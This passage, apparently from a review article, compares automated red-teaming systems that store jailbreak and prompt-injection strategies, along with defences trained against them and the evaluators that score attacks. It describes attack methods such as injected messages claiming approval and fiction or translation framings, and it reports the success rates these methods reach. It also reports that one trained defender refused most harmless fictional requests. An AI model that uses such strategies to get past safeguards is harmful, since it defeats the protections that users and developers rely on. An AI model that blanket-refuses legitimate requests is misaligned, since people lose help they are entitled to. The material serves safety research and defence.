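| OpenCodeInterpreter | 72.5 | 70.3 | 61.2 |
| ReAct agent | 75.9 | 77.8 | 68.0 |

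With the cases in the same order, removing the memory lowered the score by nine or ten points. Access to successes on other kinds of risk made no consistent difference. Starting with 36 selected successes in memory also made no consistent difference, and on OpenCodeInterpreter it gave 70.9%, slightly less than starting with an empty memory. The benefit seems to come from a few recent examples of closely related cases, which the system can collect as it runs.

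The choice among those examples hardly mattered either. When Guo and colleagues raised the penalty per step from 0.02 to 1, enough for a two-step difference to outweigh most differences in similarity, the success rate stayed about the same, at 73.7%.

Memory may help partly by correcting the agent's poor choices. Sending the plain request and then trying four established jailbreak methods in turn succeeded on 68.6% of cases, more than RedCodeAgent achieved without memory. AutoRedTeamer's ablations showed a similar pattern. With memory, RedCodeAgent beat the simple sequence by about four points and took 121 seconds per case instead of 150.

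Guo and colleagues released their code but restricted access to the accumulated memory, which they consider one of the parts most open to misuse.

### Storing lessons about the search in ASPIRE

The long-term memory in *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) stores advice on how to look for weaknesses, not the attacks themselves. The paper argues that particular injections often transfer poorly between agents, while the decisions that made a search productive can still be useful.

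ASPIRE first maps how outside content could reach each of the target agent's tools. It then proposes tests, each combining a harmful consequence, a method of injection and a place to put the injected text. One language model, the Explore expert, looks for new weaknesses, while another, the Exploit expert, revises tests that nearly worked and builds on those that succeeded. After each test, ASPIRE marks on its map which routes worked and which failed. A run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests.

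At the end, ASPIRE looks for turning points, the decisions that advanced, redirected or stalled the search. It saves each lesson in five parts:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Category | Choosing where to place injected text |
| Polarity | Warning |
| Context | The agent has repeatedly refused content from one source |
| Claim | Further rewording produced no progress |
| Action | Move to another source |

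In later runs, the system retrieves relevant lessons before each decision, but it can weaken or ignore them if the current agent behaves differently.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash was both attacker and target, memory raised the attack success rate from 45.0% to 52.4% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services, and from 32.2% to 37.8% in the more complex AgentDyn. Across four attacker models, memory added an average of about seven percentage points in each environment, or nine more successes in a full run of 128 tests.

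These percentages are not comparable with other systems' success rates because He and colleagues count the share of executed tests that succeed, and ASPIRE designs its own tests, including the user's harmless request. It can therefore focus on consequences that are easy to cause. The competing attacks had to work with fixed user tasks, and none succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. One of them, VeriGrey, had reached 67.8% on AgentDojo by a similar measure when the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was both attacker and target. So newer models resist attacks on fixed tasks much better, but ASPIRE's lead partly reflects its freedom to design its own tests.

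The memory ablation by He et al. reports only success rates, so it is unclear whether memory broadens the search or just makes it more selective. A lesson to abandon unpromising routes raises the share of successful tests even if the system finds no additional weaknesses. Another of their ablations shows that a higher success rate can accompany a narrower search. The Exploit expert alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct combinations of consequence, method and place, while the Explore expert alone succeeded in only 40.0% but found 81.

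The map of the current agent apparently matters far more than the memory of previous agents. Without the map, no test succeeded in any of the seven domains. This may be because the other parts can't build valid tests without it, in which case the experiment doesn't measure how much the map improves a working system.

### Recording why an attack worked

Mao and colleagues criticise strategy libraries for recording what worked but not the conditions that made it work. If a stored attack later fails, a tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack didn't suit the new situation.

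Suppose an agent makes a restricted change after reading a message that claims someone approved it. A strategy library would save the message, perhaps under the label "claimed authority". Mao and colleagues would save a "vulnerability concept", which also states the condition that allowed the attack: the agent doesn't check claims of approval against an independent record. On the next agent, the log can help test this explanation:

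| Did the agent check the record? | Did it make the change? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The explanation gains support |
| No | No | The explanation is incomplete, or the attack was badly worded |
| Yes | No | This agent lacks the weakness |
| Yes | Yes | Something other than a missing check allowed the change |

A strategy library would record only the second column.

The system Agent Hacks Agents (AHA) writes down its explanation before it designs the attack, and also writes a "falsifier", which is evidence that would count against the explanation. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer, by contrast, explains a success only after seeing it. After AHA's attack, another language model compares the log with the prediction and marks the prediction as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

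A concept counts as established after at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack, if

$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}\ge 0.6$$

Three confirmations in four conclusive tests are enough, at 4/6 or 0.67, but three in five are too few, at 4/7 or 0.57. The left side is the same estimate MemoAttack uses for a new unit's chance of success. JailbreakSkill, by contrast, accepts a skill after one success.

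### Evidence for the criticism

Mao and colleagues tested AHA on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Combining these with three benchmarks gave 18 settings, in which AHA established 117 concepts. They then froze what each method had stored and allowed it only one attack on each new test case.

| Stored material | Average success rate (%) | Queries during discovery |
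|---|---|---|
| AHA's concepts | 47.0 | 1,228 |
| AHA's concepts, no falsifiers | 33.6 | not reported |
| AutoRISE's attack programs | 32.8 | 1,743 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies | 30.2 | 6,604 |
| None (the benchmarks' published attacks) | 37.0 | none |

AutoRISE, which writes and revises an attack program, was the strongest of the five competing search methods. However, the attacks published with the benchmarks did better than all five, and slightly better than AHA on one benchmark. AHA's average lead over the best alternative is therefore ten points, not the 14 reported in the paper's abstract.

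The best evidence for the criticism is the ablation without falsifiers, which removed nearly all of AHA's lead over AutoRISE. But the falsifier affects both which concepts AHA accepts and what it stores about them, so better selection could account for part of the difference. Accepting a concept after its first success, instead of waiting for repeated confirmation, lowered the average by only about four points.

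The comparison put AutoDAN-Turbo at a disadvantage. It had only one attempt, so there was no previous answer to base its search on, and Mao and colleagues had it search by the goal of the attack instead. AHA also used stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to discover its concepts, while AutoDAN-Turbo used Qwen 3.7 Max. When AHA used Qwen too, in tests on DeepSeek's model, its average lead over AutoDAN-Turbo fell from 16 points to eight. On one of the three benchmarks, the remaining lead was a single test case out of 98.

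The main comparison also lacks a run in which the same model writes one attack per case without stored material, so it is unclear how much the concepts add.

### Whether concepts transfer better

AHA's concepts clearly helped on new cases within the settings where the system had found them, and they kept much of their effectiveness in other settings. On one benchmark with Claude Code, concepts found with a different model achieved, on average, 88% of the success rate of concepts found with the target model. Results varied widely between pairs of models. DeepSeek's concepts succeeded on 86.7% of cases with MiniMax's model, compared with 75.6% for MiniMax's own concepts. MiniMax's concepts succeeded on only 43.3% of cases with Moonshot's model, compared with 71.1% for Moonshot's own.

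Transferring concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered scores by six points in one direction and nine in the other. The transferred concepts still averaged 37.7% on Codex and 40.8% on Claude Code, more than any competing method achieved with material it had discovered on those agents.

The experiments don't show that recording conditions makes attacks transfer better, because Mao and colleagues moved only the concepts to new models and agents. They would need to move AutoDAN-Turbo's library, or concepts without falsifiers, in the same way and see whether success falls further. A more direct test of their argument would be to predict from the stated conditions which attacks will fail on a new agent, and then check. Concepts from a benchmark with live business software transferred poorly to AgentDyn, succeeding in only 7.7% of cases. Mao and colleagues suggest that these concepts depended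 on features of that software, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

AHA also links concepts when one can supply a condition that another needs. Attacks that used a linked pair beat attacks that used a single concept by four and six points on two benchmarks, but did seven points worse on the third. On the first two, linked pairs also beat pairs with no recorded link by at least 11 points, so the links seem useful for choosing which strategies to combine.

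Developers can also use stated conditions to work out what to repair. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family of weaknesses, such as an authorisation check before a restricted action. Together, the patches lowered AHA's success rate on one benchmark from 76% to 35%, while the best general-purpose filter lowered it to 49%. These tests replayed existing attacks, so they don't show how well the patches would work against an attacker that knew about them.

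## Defences trained on strategies instead of single prompts

A developer can use a strategy library too. An attacker model can apply each stored strategy to thousands of requests, and the developer can train the target model to refuse the resulting prompts. If the target learns to recognise the strategy itself, it also refuses new prompts that use it. But the developer has the harder task, because an attacker needs only one strategy that still works.

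### What a model learns from refusing prompts

Safety training typically relies on a fixed set of adversarial prompts from human testers or existing attacks, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes. A model can learn to refuse those prompts by recognising their stock phrases or layout, and the same strategy then works again in different words.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) shows how narrow the protection can be. The researchers used AlphaSteer, a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations so that it refuses, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained the defence on prompts from one attack, then added others. The table gives StrongREJECT scores in percent, where lower is safer:

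| Attacks in the training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Each attack became much weaker once its prompts were in the training data, but adding prompts from AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer lowered PAIR's score by less than three points. Mazeika and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model on GCG's strings.

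Training on strategies would have to achieve more. If *q* is a request and *s*(*q*) is the same request after an attacker has applied strategy *s*, the model should satisfy

$$\text{response}(s(q))\approx\text{response}(q)$$

for requests and wordings that were not in the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) accordingly describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance: the harmful intent stays the same, but the wrapping changes the answer. The condition should also hold when *q* is harmless. A model that refuses all fiction will resist every jailbreak that uses fiction, but it will be useless to a novelist.

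Consistency training addresses this goal directly by teaching the model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), one version of the method strongly protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, often reduced jailbreaks at least as much, but it also reduced helpfulness more. The on-policy study used 100 HarmBench requests with jailbreak versions from PAIR for training, and 100 other requests in the same format for testing. It therefore tested whether the protection extends to new requests, but not to new strategies.

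### Two rounds between an attacker and a defender

Wang et al. alternately train an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker is a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The defender starts as RR, a version of Llama 3 8B already hardened against jailbreaks.

The attacker begins with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten jailbreak papers and applies them to 4,000 harmful requests. It then reviews its failures and revises the strategies or proposes new ones. Wang et al. also fine-tune the attacker on its successes, so it stores part of what it learns in its weights, unlike AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker model. They then train the defender to refuse the prompts that worked, and add 20,000 ordinary conversations to the training data to keep it helpful. The defender learns from the prompts, not from descriptions of the strategies, so any wider protection has to come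 from the variety of those prompts.

For the test, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 100 new requests, so the success rates below are ASR@8. Wang et al. also tried the attacker on LAT, another hardened version of Llama 3 8B, which they had not used in the training.

| Stage | Success on the defender (%) | Success on LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55 | 39 |
| After training the attacker | 73 | 57 |
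| After training the defender | 4 | not applicable |
| After training the attacker again | 9 | 60 |
| After training the defender again | 7 | not applicable |

The first round of defender training nearly stopped the attacker. Wang et al. call these attacks unseen, but the same attacker had produced the training prompts, so it was mainly the requests that were new. The second round changed the result by only two requests out of 100. The attacker's success against LAT, however, kept rising, so its strategies still worked on a model that had not trained against them.

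There is some evidence that the defender learned more than individual prompts. Role-play and fiction made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions became the most common.

The low success rate after the first round may also reflect a limited attacker. When Wang et al. used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker instead, it succeeded on only 8% of requests to the original defender, while the stronger attacker succeeded on 73%. The 9% rate on the trained defender therefore doesn't mean that few weaknesses were left.

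Wang et al. also tested five attacks that they had left out of the attacker's starting material. The original defender already resisted four of them. The fifth, which combines a template with a random search for a suffix, succeeded on 100% of requests to the original defender, 96% after the first round of training and 38% after the second. Training reduced this attack's success less than the attacker's own, which fell from 73% to 4%.

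Even the drop to 38% is uncertain, because it comes from a rule-based evaluator. A language-model evaluator classified most of these attacks on the original defender as failures. RR's answers sometimes contain unreadable text, so the defender may partly have learned to refuse in words the rules recognise.

The average score on 11 tests of ordinary ability hardly moved, from 56.2 to 56.3, but this hides large changes in both directions:

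| Test | Original defender | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 68.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.2 | 50.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.7 | 42.7 |
| ToxiGen (recognising hate speech) | 41.7 | 52.6 |

None of the 11 tests measures how often the defender refuses harmless requests. Wang et al. used XSTest, a standard set of safe requests that sound dangerous, as training data.

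An attack from another group later defeated the trained defenders. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, report success rates above 92% on all the defenders that Wang et al. released. DARWIN, which is separate from Ma and colleagues' RedDarwin, combines strategies from a growing pool. Its main tests allowed 60 queries per request. If the same limit applied here, repetition alone could have raised a success rate of 7% with eight prompts to at most

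$$1-(1-0.07)^{60/8}\approx 42\%$$

Different requests and evaluators may explain some of the remaining gap, but DARWIN probably also used strategies that the defenders' training had not covered.

### Training on framings the attacker finds for itself

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested more directly whether varied training attacks protect against unfamiliar ones. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, without showing it any jailbreaks. It rewrites a request several times, and training favours the rewrites with the highest reward:

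$$\text{reward}=\text{bypass}\times\text{intent}$$

The reward is the product of two scores. The bypass score is the StrongREJECT score of the target's answer, and the intent score measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. If a rewrite softens the request until the target answers it, the answer might score 0.9 for bypass but only 0.1 for intent, for a reward of 0.09.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites, then tested it with five attacks it had not trained on. These StrongREJECT scores are averages over two benchmarks:

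| Attack | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | −62% |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | −52% |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | −50% |
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | −24% |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | +48% |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | −43% |

When Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with prompts from PAIR instead, the average fell by only 28.6%, and the protection was weakest against attacks unlike PAIR. They conclude that their attacker had found basic framings that many published attacks share.

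The results for each attack fit this explanation. The training helped most against attacks that reframe a request in ordinary language, which the attacker had learned to do. It didn't help against translation, which works differently. Translation scores rose, but they were low throughout, so the increase matters little in itself.

The control used only one family of attacks. To show that discovered framings are better training data than a human-made library, the researchers would also need to train on prompts from many published strategies. The attacker may not have been fully independent of examples either, since its base model, like AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker models, was probably trained on text about jailbreaks.

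The training that protected the defender also made it less useful. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but only 44.4% of the 250 safe requests in XSTest, and only 8% of those set in a harmless context such as a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals, arguing that they target the framings most jailbreaks use. But by the condition above, the defender should have learned to recognise harmful requests within fiction instead of refusing most requests with a fictional setting.

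### Training a guard on a growing pool

Qi and colleagues trained a separate guard, a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the target. Their attacker collects strategies from public sources, creates variants by mutation and crossover, and discards near-duplicates and weak candidates. As the pool grows, the guard trains on new prompts, and the guard's results influence which strategies the attacker develops next.

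Their comparison of training methods is close to a direct test of prompts against strategies. The researchers matched the amount of training data and measured the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught, averaged over nine benchmarks:

| Training material | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts from an attacker with 200 strategies | 89.6 |
| New prompts from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3 |
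| New prompts from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5 |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the guard | 91.7 |
| Growing pool, with feedback from the guard | 95.0 |

With the same 200 strategies, a guard trained on newly generated prompts caught 2.9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than one trained on a fixed set. Letting the strategy pool grow in response to the guard added another 2.5 points. Together, these changes roughly halved the share of harmful prompts that got through, from 10.4% to 5.0%.

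The guard also improved against families of attacks excluded from its training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the pool held 50 strategies and 26% when it held 200. Further training with the pool fixed at 50 reduced their success only to 49%, so most of the improvement came from the added strategies.

Unlike the CHASE defender, the guard also trained on disguised harmless requests, which taught it not to treat a request as harmful just because it was disguised. It let through 97.6% of XSTest's safe requests and 80.0% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench figure fell to 59.0% without the disguised examples and to 25.0% without any harmless training data. Removing either also made the guard catch more harmful prompts, so a high detection rate can be a sign of indiscriminate blocking.

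### How many strategies are there?

A defence can cover every strategy in advance only if there aren't too many of them. The most detailed attempt to map attack strategies, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), covers prompt injection. It classifies injections by how an attacker constructs the text, regardless of the text's goal or how it reaches the model.

They started from six decisions that a model makes about an instruction, such as where it came from and whether there is a good reason to comply, and defined a class of attack for each. They compared these classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. A language model labelled 8,663 attack templates, and its labels agreed closely with those that one of the researchers assigned to a sample. The median template from existing benchmarks combined three techniques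 from two classes. Some of the techniques, such as personas, came from research on jailbreaks.

This supports the view that new attacks mostly recombine familiar parts. A survey of jailbreaks, also titled *SoK* (2026), reports that most attacks reuse fixed patterns devised by people. But the six classes are so broad that almost any injection will fit one. The first class includes plain commands, so it covers injections that match no other class. Damianakis and Psounis themselves call the number six a heuristic and expect the techniques within each class to multiply.

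The size of the space also depends on the level of detail. Their scheme has three levels, and the number of combinations grows quickly from one to the next:

| Level | Entries | Combinations of one to three entries |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 | 41 |
| Techniques | 34 | 6,579 |
| Sub-techniques | 131 | 374,791 |

Qi and colleagues count about eight million sequences of three strategies from their pool of 200, because they treat different orders as different attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also describes jailbreaks as assembled from simpler techniques, but calls the space large and evolving. The two views can both be right about the numbers, but they differ on what a defender has to learn. If training on the individual techniques also protects against their combinations, 34 techniques is a manageable number. If each combination is a new problem, even thousands of training examples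 will leave most of the space uncovered.

Older experiments suggest that models do have trouble with combinations of techniques. *h4rm3l* (2024) generated 10,460 attacks on six models and found that success generally rose with the number of techniques in an attack. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024), a random combination of text transformations was on average about as effective as a single one, and the researchers could sample thousands of them. Both studies attacked existing models, so they don't show how a model trained on each technique separately would handle the combinations.

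New abilities can also enlarge the space of strategies that work. A model that reads a cipher or a rare language badly will give poor answers to requests in it, which limits the harm. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) suggests that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at these encodings. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* found that more capable models were more vulnerable to an attack that teaches the model a code within the prompt. A defender who had covered every strategy that worked on an older model would still have to check the new model for strategies that were too difficult for the old one.

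The strategies an attacker finds are a poor guide to all those that exist. *CoFiBreak* (2026) counted the distinct strategies among equal numbers of successful attacks from several methods. On three commercial models, its method found between 1.6 and 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, a competing attack. A developer who trained only on SEMA's results would have missed many strategies that were already available. The most successful strategies also differed between models.

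This is a particular problem when the attacker and defender learn together. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model for both roles and acknowledges that the starting requests and the model's own creativity limit the variety of attacks. Outside sources may help. When Qi and colleagues stopped collecting external strategies, DARWIN's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%.

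### Keeping up with new attacks

A defender who can't prepare for every attack in advance may still be able to adapt quickly enough. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this with harmless prompts and jailbreaks collected over ten months and sorted by date. People labelled the first month's prompts, and a detector then kept retraining on its own labels. It performed as well as a detector trained on correct labels for the whole period, which suggests that each month's jailbreaks shared features with earlier ones. To find new kinds of jailbreaks, the researchers added a second system that tests whether a template can draw out harmful answers when combined with different requests.

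Repeatedly retraining the target model can erode its other abilities, a risk that updating a detector avoids because the target stays unchanged. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that repeatedly training all the weights of a Llama 3.1 model severely damaged its general knowledge. Training a small set of additional weights as a safety patch preserved performance better and needed only safety data. Developers could then train another patch after each round of red teaming.

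In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender at the same time, using comparisons between pairs of answers instead of absolute scores. They report that the defender became both more helpful and harder to attack.

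## What the systems share and what the library adds

The systems in this table all keep something from one attack for the next. AutoDAN-Reasoning is missing because it uses AutoDAN-Turbo's library unchanged.

| System | Starting material | What it stores | What triggers a new entry | How it chooses entries | Removal | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Empty library, 40 names of persuasion techniques | Strategies with example prompts | A higher score than another attempt | Similar target answers, then largest gain | None | Targets, attacker models, requests |
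| AutoRedTeamer | Four human-made attacks, then research papers | Attack programs and their records | A program succeeds on 30% of test requests | A language model reads the records | None described | Not tested separately |
| MemoAttack | Empty memory | Strategies with records of success and failure | The attacker model invents or revises one | Random draws weighted by record | Automatic | New requests |
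| JailbreakSkill | 16 published techniques | Rewriting instructions and programs | Success on one unsolved request | Record in the risk category | By hand | Targets, requests |
| Genesis | Empty library | Strategies as text or code, with scores | Every attempt | Similar tasks | None | Models, tasks |
| RedCodeAgent | Empty memory, five rewriting tools | Whole successful attempts | A success | Similar cases, favouring short attempts | None described | Kinds of risk |
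| ASPIRE | Empty memory | Lessons about the search | A turning point in a finished run | Relevance to the current decision | None described | Agents |
| AHA | No concepts, some sample injections | Explanations with their conditions | Three confirmations | Match with the new case | Falsified concepts only guide the search | Models, agents, benchmarks |

Six of the eight systems begin with an empty store, but fewer begin without human strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer has a list of persuasion techniques, and RedCodeAgent's tools include established jailbreak methods. Mao and colleagues gave AHA and its competitors examples from an existing collection of injections for indirect attacks. MemoAttack, Genesis and ASPIRE appear to come closest to starting from nothing, though ASPIRE stores advice about searching instead of strategies. Even their attacker models were probably trained on text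 about jailbreaks.

Other methods keep or refine different things. T-MAP and IterInject, two of the methods that Mao and colleagues compared with AHA, keep an archive of the best attacks and a bank of seed prompts. EvoSynth evolves executable attack programs and repairs them when they fail, and AutoRISE also revises an attack program. AgenticRed evolves whole teams of cooperating agents. Learning to Coordinate trains a model to reorganise such a team during an attack.

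### Isolating the library's effect

If a system with a library succeeds more often than one without, the reason could be a stronger attacker model, more queries or a more lenient scorer. To isolate the library, researchers would keep the models the same and attack new requests with three versions of the system. One has the full library and one has an empty library. The third has a shuffled library, which contains the same strategies but with their records randomly exchanged, so that the system can't tell which strategy suits the situation. The library's total effect then splits into two parts:

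$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{empty}}=(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{shuffled}})+(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{shuffled}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{empty}})$$

The first bracket measures the value of choosing well, and the second measures the value of giving the attacker model any strategies at all.

The comparison also has to include the queries spent on building the library. If construction took *C* queries and the library then serves *n* requests with *q* queries each, the version with an empty library should get

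$$q_{\text{empty}}=q+\frac{C}{n}$$

queries per request. Suppose AutoDAN-Turbo's library took 57,500 queries. For a single run through HarmBench's 400 requests, the empty version would get 294 queries per request instead of 150. Over 10,000 requests, it would get only 156.

Small effects are easier to detect if researchers compare the versions request by request. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares MemoAttack and GAP this way, using 150 requests per target. On Kimi K2.5, MemoAttack succeeded on every request that GAP did, plus 16 more. If the two attacks were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. The success rates of 93.33% to 96.67% in the paper's abstract also come from this experiment.

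Several developers have run parts of the three-way experiment. The table collects one result from each, with success rates in percent:

| System | No stored experience | With stored experience | Random choice | When the store filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoAttack | 81.9 | 98.6 | 84.7 | Partly before the test |
| AutoRedTeamer's memory | 43 | 69 | 12 | During the test |
| Genesis | 29.9 | 44.5 | not tested | During the test |
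| RedCodeAgent | 61.2 | 72.5 | not tested | During the test |
| ASPIRE | 45.0 | 52.4 | not tested | Before the test |

Stored experience helped in all five cases, by 7 to 26 percentage points. Where the store filled during the test, building it took no separate queries, so these results come closest to a fair accounting. But they don't completely isolate the effect of reuse between requests. In Genesis, for example, part of the gain may come from remembering earlier attempts at the same task.

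MemoAttack's random version comes closest to a shuffled library. On that evidence, choosing suitable strategies accounts for about 14 of the 17 points, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 72 requests. AutoRedTeamer's random version is less informative because poor combinations can garble the request.

None of these papers both compares full, empty and shuffled libraries and reports the total number of queries used to build the library. AutoDAN-Turbo still lacks even the comparison with an empty library.

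### Learning to Coordinate

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) come close to a fair comparison between systems in *Learning to Coordinate*. They gave AutoDAN-Turbo, AutoRedTeamer and several other attacks the same attacker model, target and evaluator, limited each attack to eight million tokens, and listed preparation tokens separately.

L2C divides an attack among several agents, such as one that drafts a prompt and one that reviews it. A controller model reads a log of what each agent received and produced. If the review never reached the agent writing the final prompt, the controller can add the missing connection. After each attempt, it can keep the arrangement, rewrite an agent's instructions, reorganise the team, or lock the arrangement to save tokens.

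To train the controller, Xing and colleagues tried different actions from the same point in an attack and continued each one five times. The actions that clearly raised the success rate or lowered the cost became training examples. L2C starts a new arrangement for every request, so it carries over only what the controller learned in training.

The main test used 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks on each. These results are with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model. The token and query counts are averages per attack on Llama 3.1 70B.

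| Attack | Success on Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Success on GPT-5.4 (%) | Tokens (millions) | Target queries | Preparation tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5 | 59.0 | 2.45 | 18.4 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 76.2 | 68.5 | 4.10 | 15.6 | 4,250 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0 | 71.0 | 3.85 | 13.8 | 6,800 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5 | 75.5 | 5.60 | 11.5 | 18,500 |
| EvoSynth | 83.1 | 76.5 | 5.20 | 10.8 | 15,200 |
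| L2C | 84.5 | 78.0 | 3.35 | 7.6 | 12,400 |

AutoDAN-Turbo beat PAIR by 7.7 points on Llama and 9.5 on GPT-5.4, and its lead stayed within that range with two other attacker models. The library is one of several differences between the two attacks, so its own contribution may be larger or smaller than that lead.

PAIR also left much of its token budget unused. It failed in 31.5% of its attacks on Llama, but at most 10% of all its attacks used more than 5.4 million tokens. At least two thirds of its failures therefore ended with about a third of the budget unused, and more attempts might have narrowed the gap.

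AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer queries than PAIR but used two thirds more tokens. Its preparation adds about 8.9 million tokens per attack when spread over the 477 attacks on one target, more than the token limit for the attack itself.

L2C's ablations suggest that adapting during an attack can matter about as much as the library. When Xing and colleagues froze each team's initial arrangement and instructions, the success rate on Llama fell from 84.5% to 77.8%, close to AutoDAN-Turbo's.

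These results need confirmation because some are impossible under the stated design. For example, no whole number of successes out of 477 gives AutoDAN-Turbo's 76.2% or EvoSynth's 83.1%. Missing attacks might explain this, but Xing and colleagues do not report any.

### How scorer errors become strategies

Liu and colleagues define a strategy by the scorer's rating, so a prompt that gets the target to write something that only looks harmful counts as much as a real jailbreak. The library then stores the scorer's mistakes as strategies.

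Suppose a strategy really succeeds with probability *p*, and the scorer mistakes a share *f* of its failures for successes. If the scorer recognises all real successes, the strategy's apparent success rate is

$$\hat p=p+f(1-p)$$

Here are two invented strategies:

| Strategy | Real success rate | Failures mistaken for successes | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 52% |

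The system will prefer B, although A works twice as often. More trials won't help, because they only make the 52% estimate more precise. MemoAttack's probation and JailbreakSkill's uncertainty bonus guard against lucky results, but not against a scorer that makes the same mistake every time.

A separate evaluator would reveal the problem if researchers applied it to each strategy instead of only to the final success rate. But evaluators often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with human labels. On answers that the other three had misjudged, the remaining evaluator usually did badly too, and in one case it was right only 17% of the time.

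The same study offers some evidence that searches exploit these errors. In several attacks, people did not rate the answers as consistently more harmful as the attack progressed. In one comparison, an attack that sends many random variations of a prompt had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. None of the attacks kept a strategy library, so the study doesn't measure how many such errors would end up in one.

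An ablation of AHA shows that success during discovery can be a poor guide to a library's value. Every ten rounds, a separate model called the Critic checks AHA's concepts for faults, including gaps in coverage, poor hypotheses and attacks that exploit the scoring. Without the Critic, success during discovery fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by 17.8 points. Because the Critic checks for several kinds of fault, the loss was not necessarily due to scoring errors.

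### How often evaluators are wrong

Several studies from 2026 compared evaluators with human judgements of answers to jailbreak prompts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on the same 400 answers. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time, and a version of StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, had the highest agreement at 92.3%. All the answers came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

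Three other studies report both kinds of error:

| Study | Failures counted as successes (%) | Successes missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard*, three evaluators combined | 2.3 | 23.6 |
| *Learning to Coordinate*, HarmBench classifier | 4.5 to 6.2 | 8.0 to 10.2 |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, several evaluators combined | 37.9 | 16.4 |

The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* were cautious and missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. A scorer with this fault would leave useful strategies out of a library. Some of the figures from Xing and colleagues are again doubtful. They report 91.5% agreement on what should be 100 answers, where the rate should be a whole number.

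The third row comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models with a fixed set of known attacks. Its evaluator can't have wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout the benchmark, because it would then have reported at least that share of all answers as unsafe, and the reported share under attack was 18.65%. The human-labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the typical answer in the benchmark, which may include many plain refusals.

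A library's entries come from the answers its scorer accepts, so the important number is the share of accepted answers that are really harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the scorer accepts 45 of them along with 5% of the 950 harmless ones. It is right about 95% of the time, yet more than half of the roughly 93 answers it accepts are harmless.

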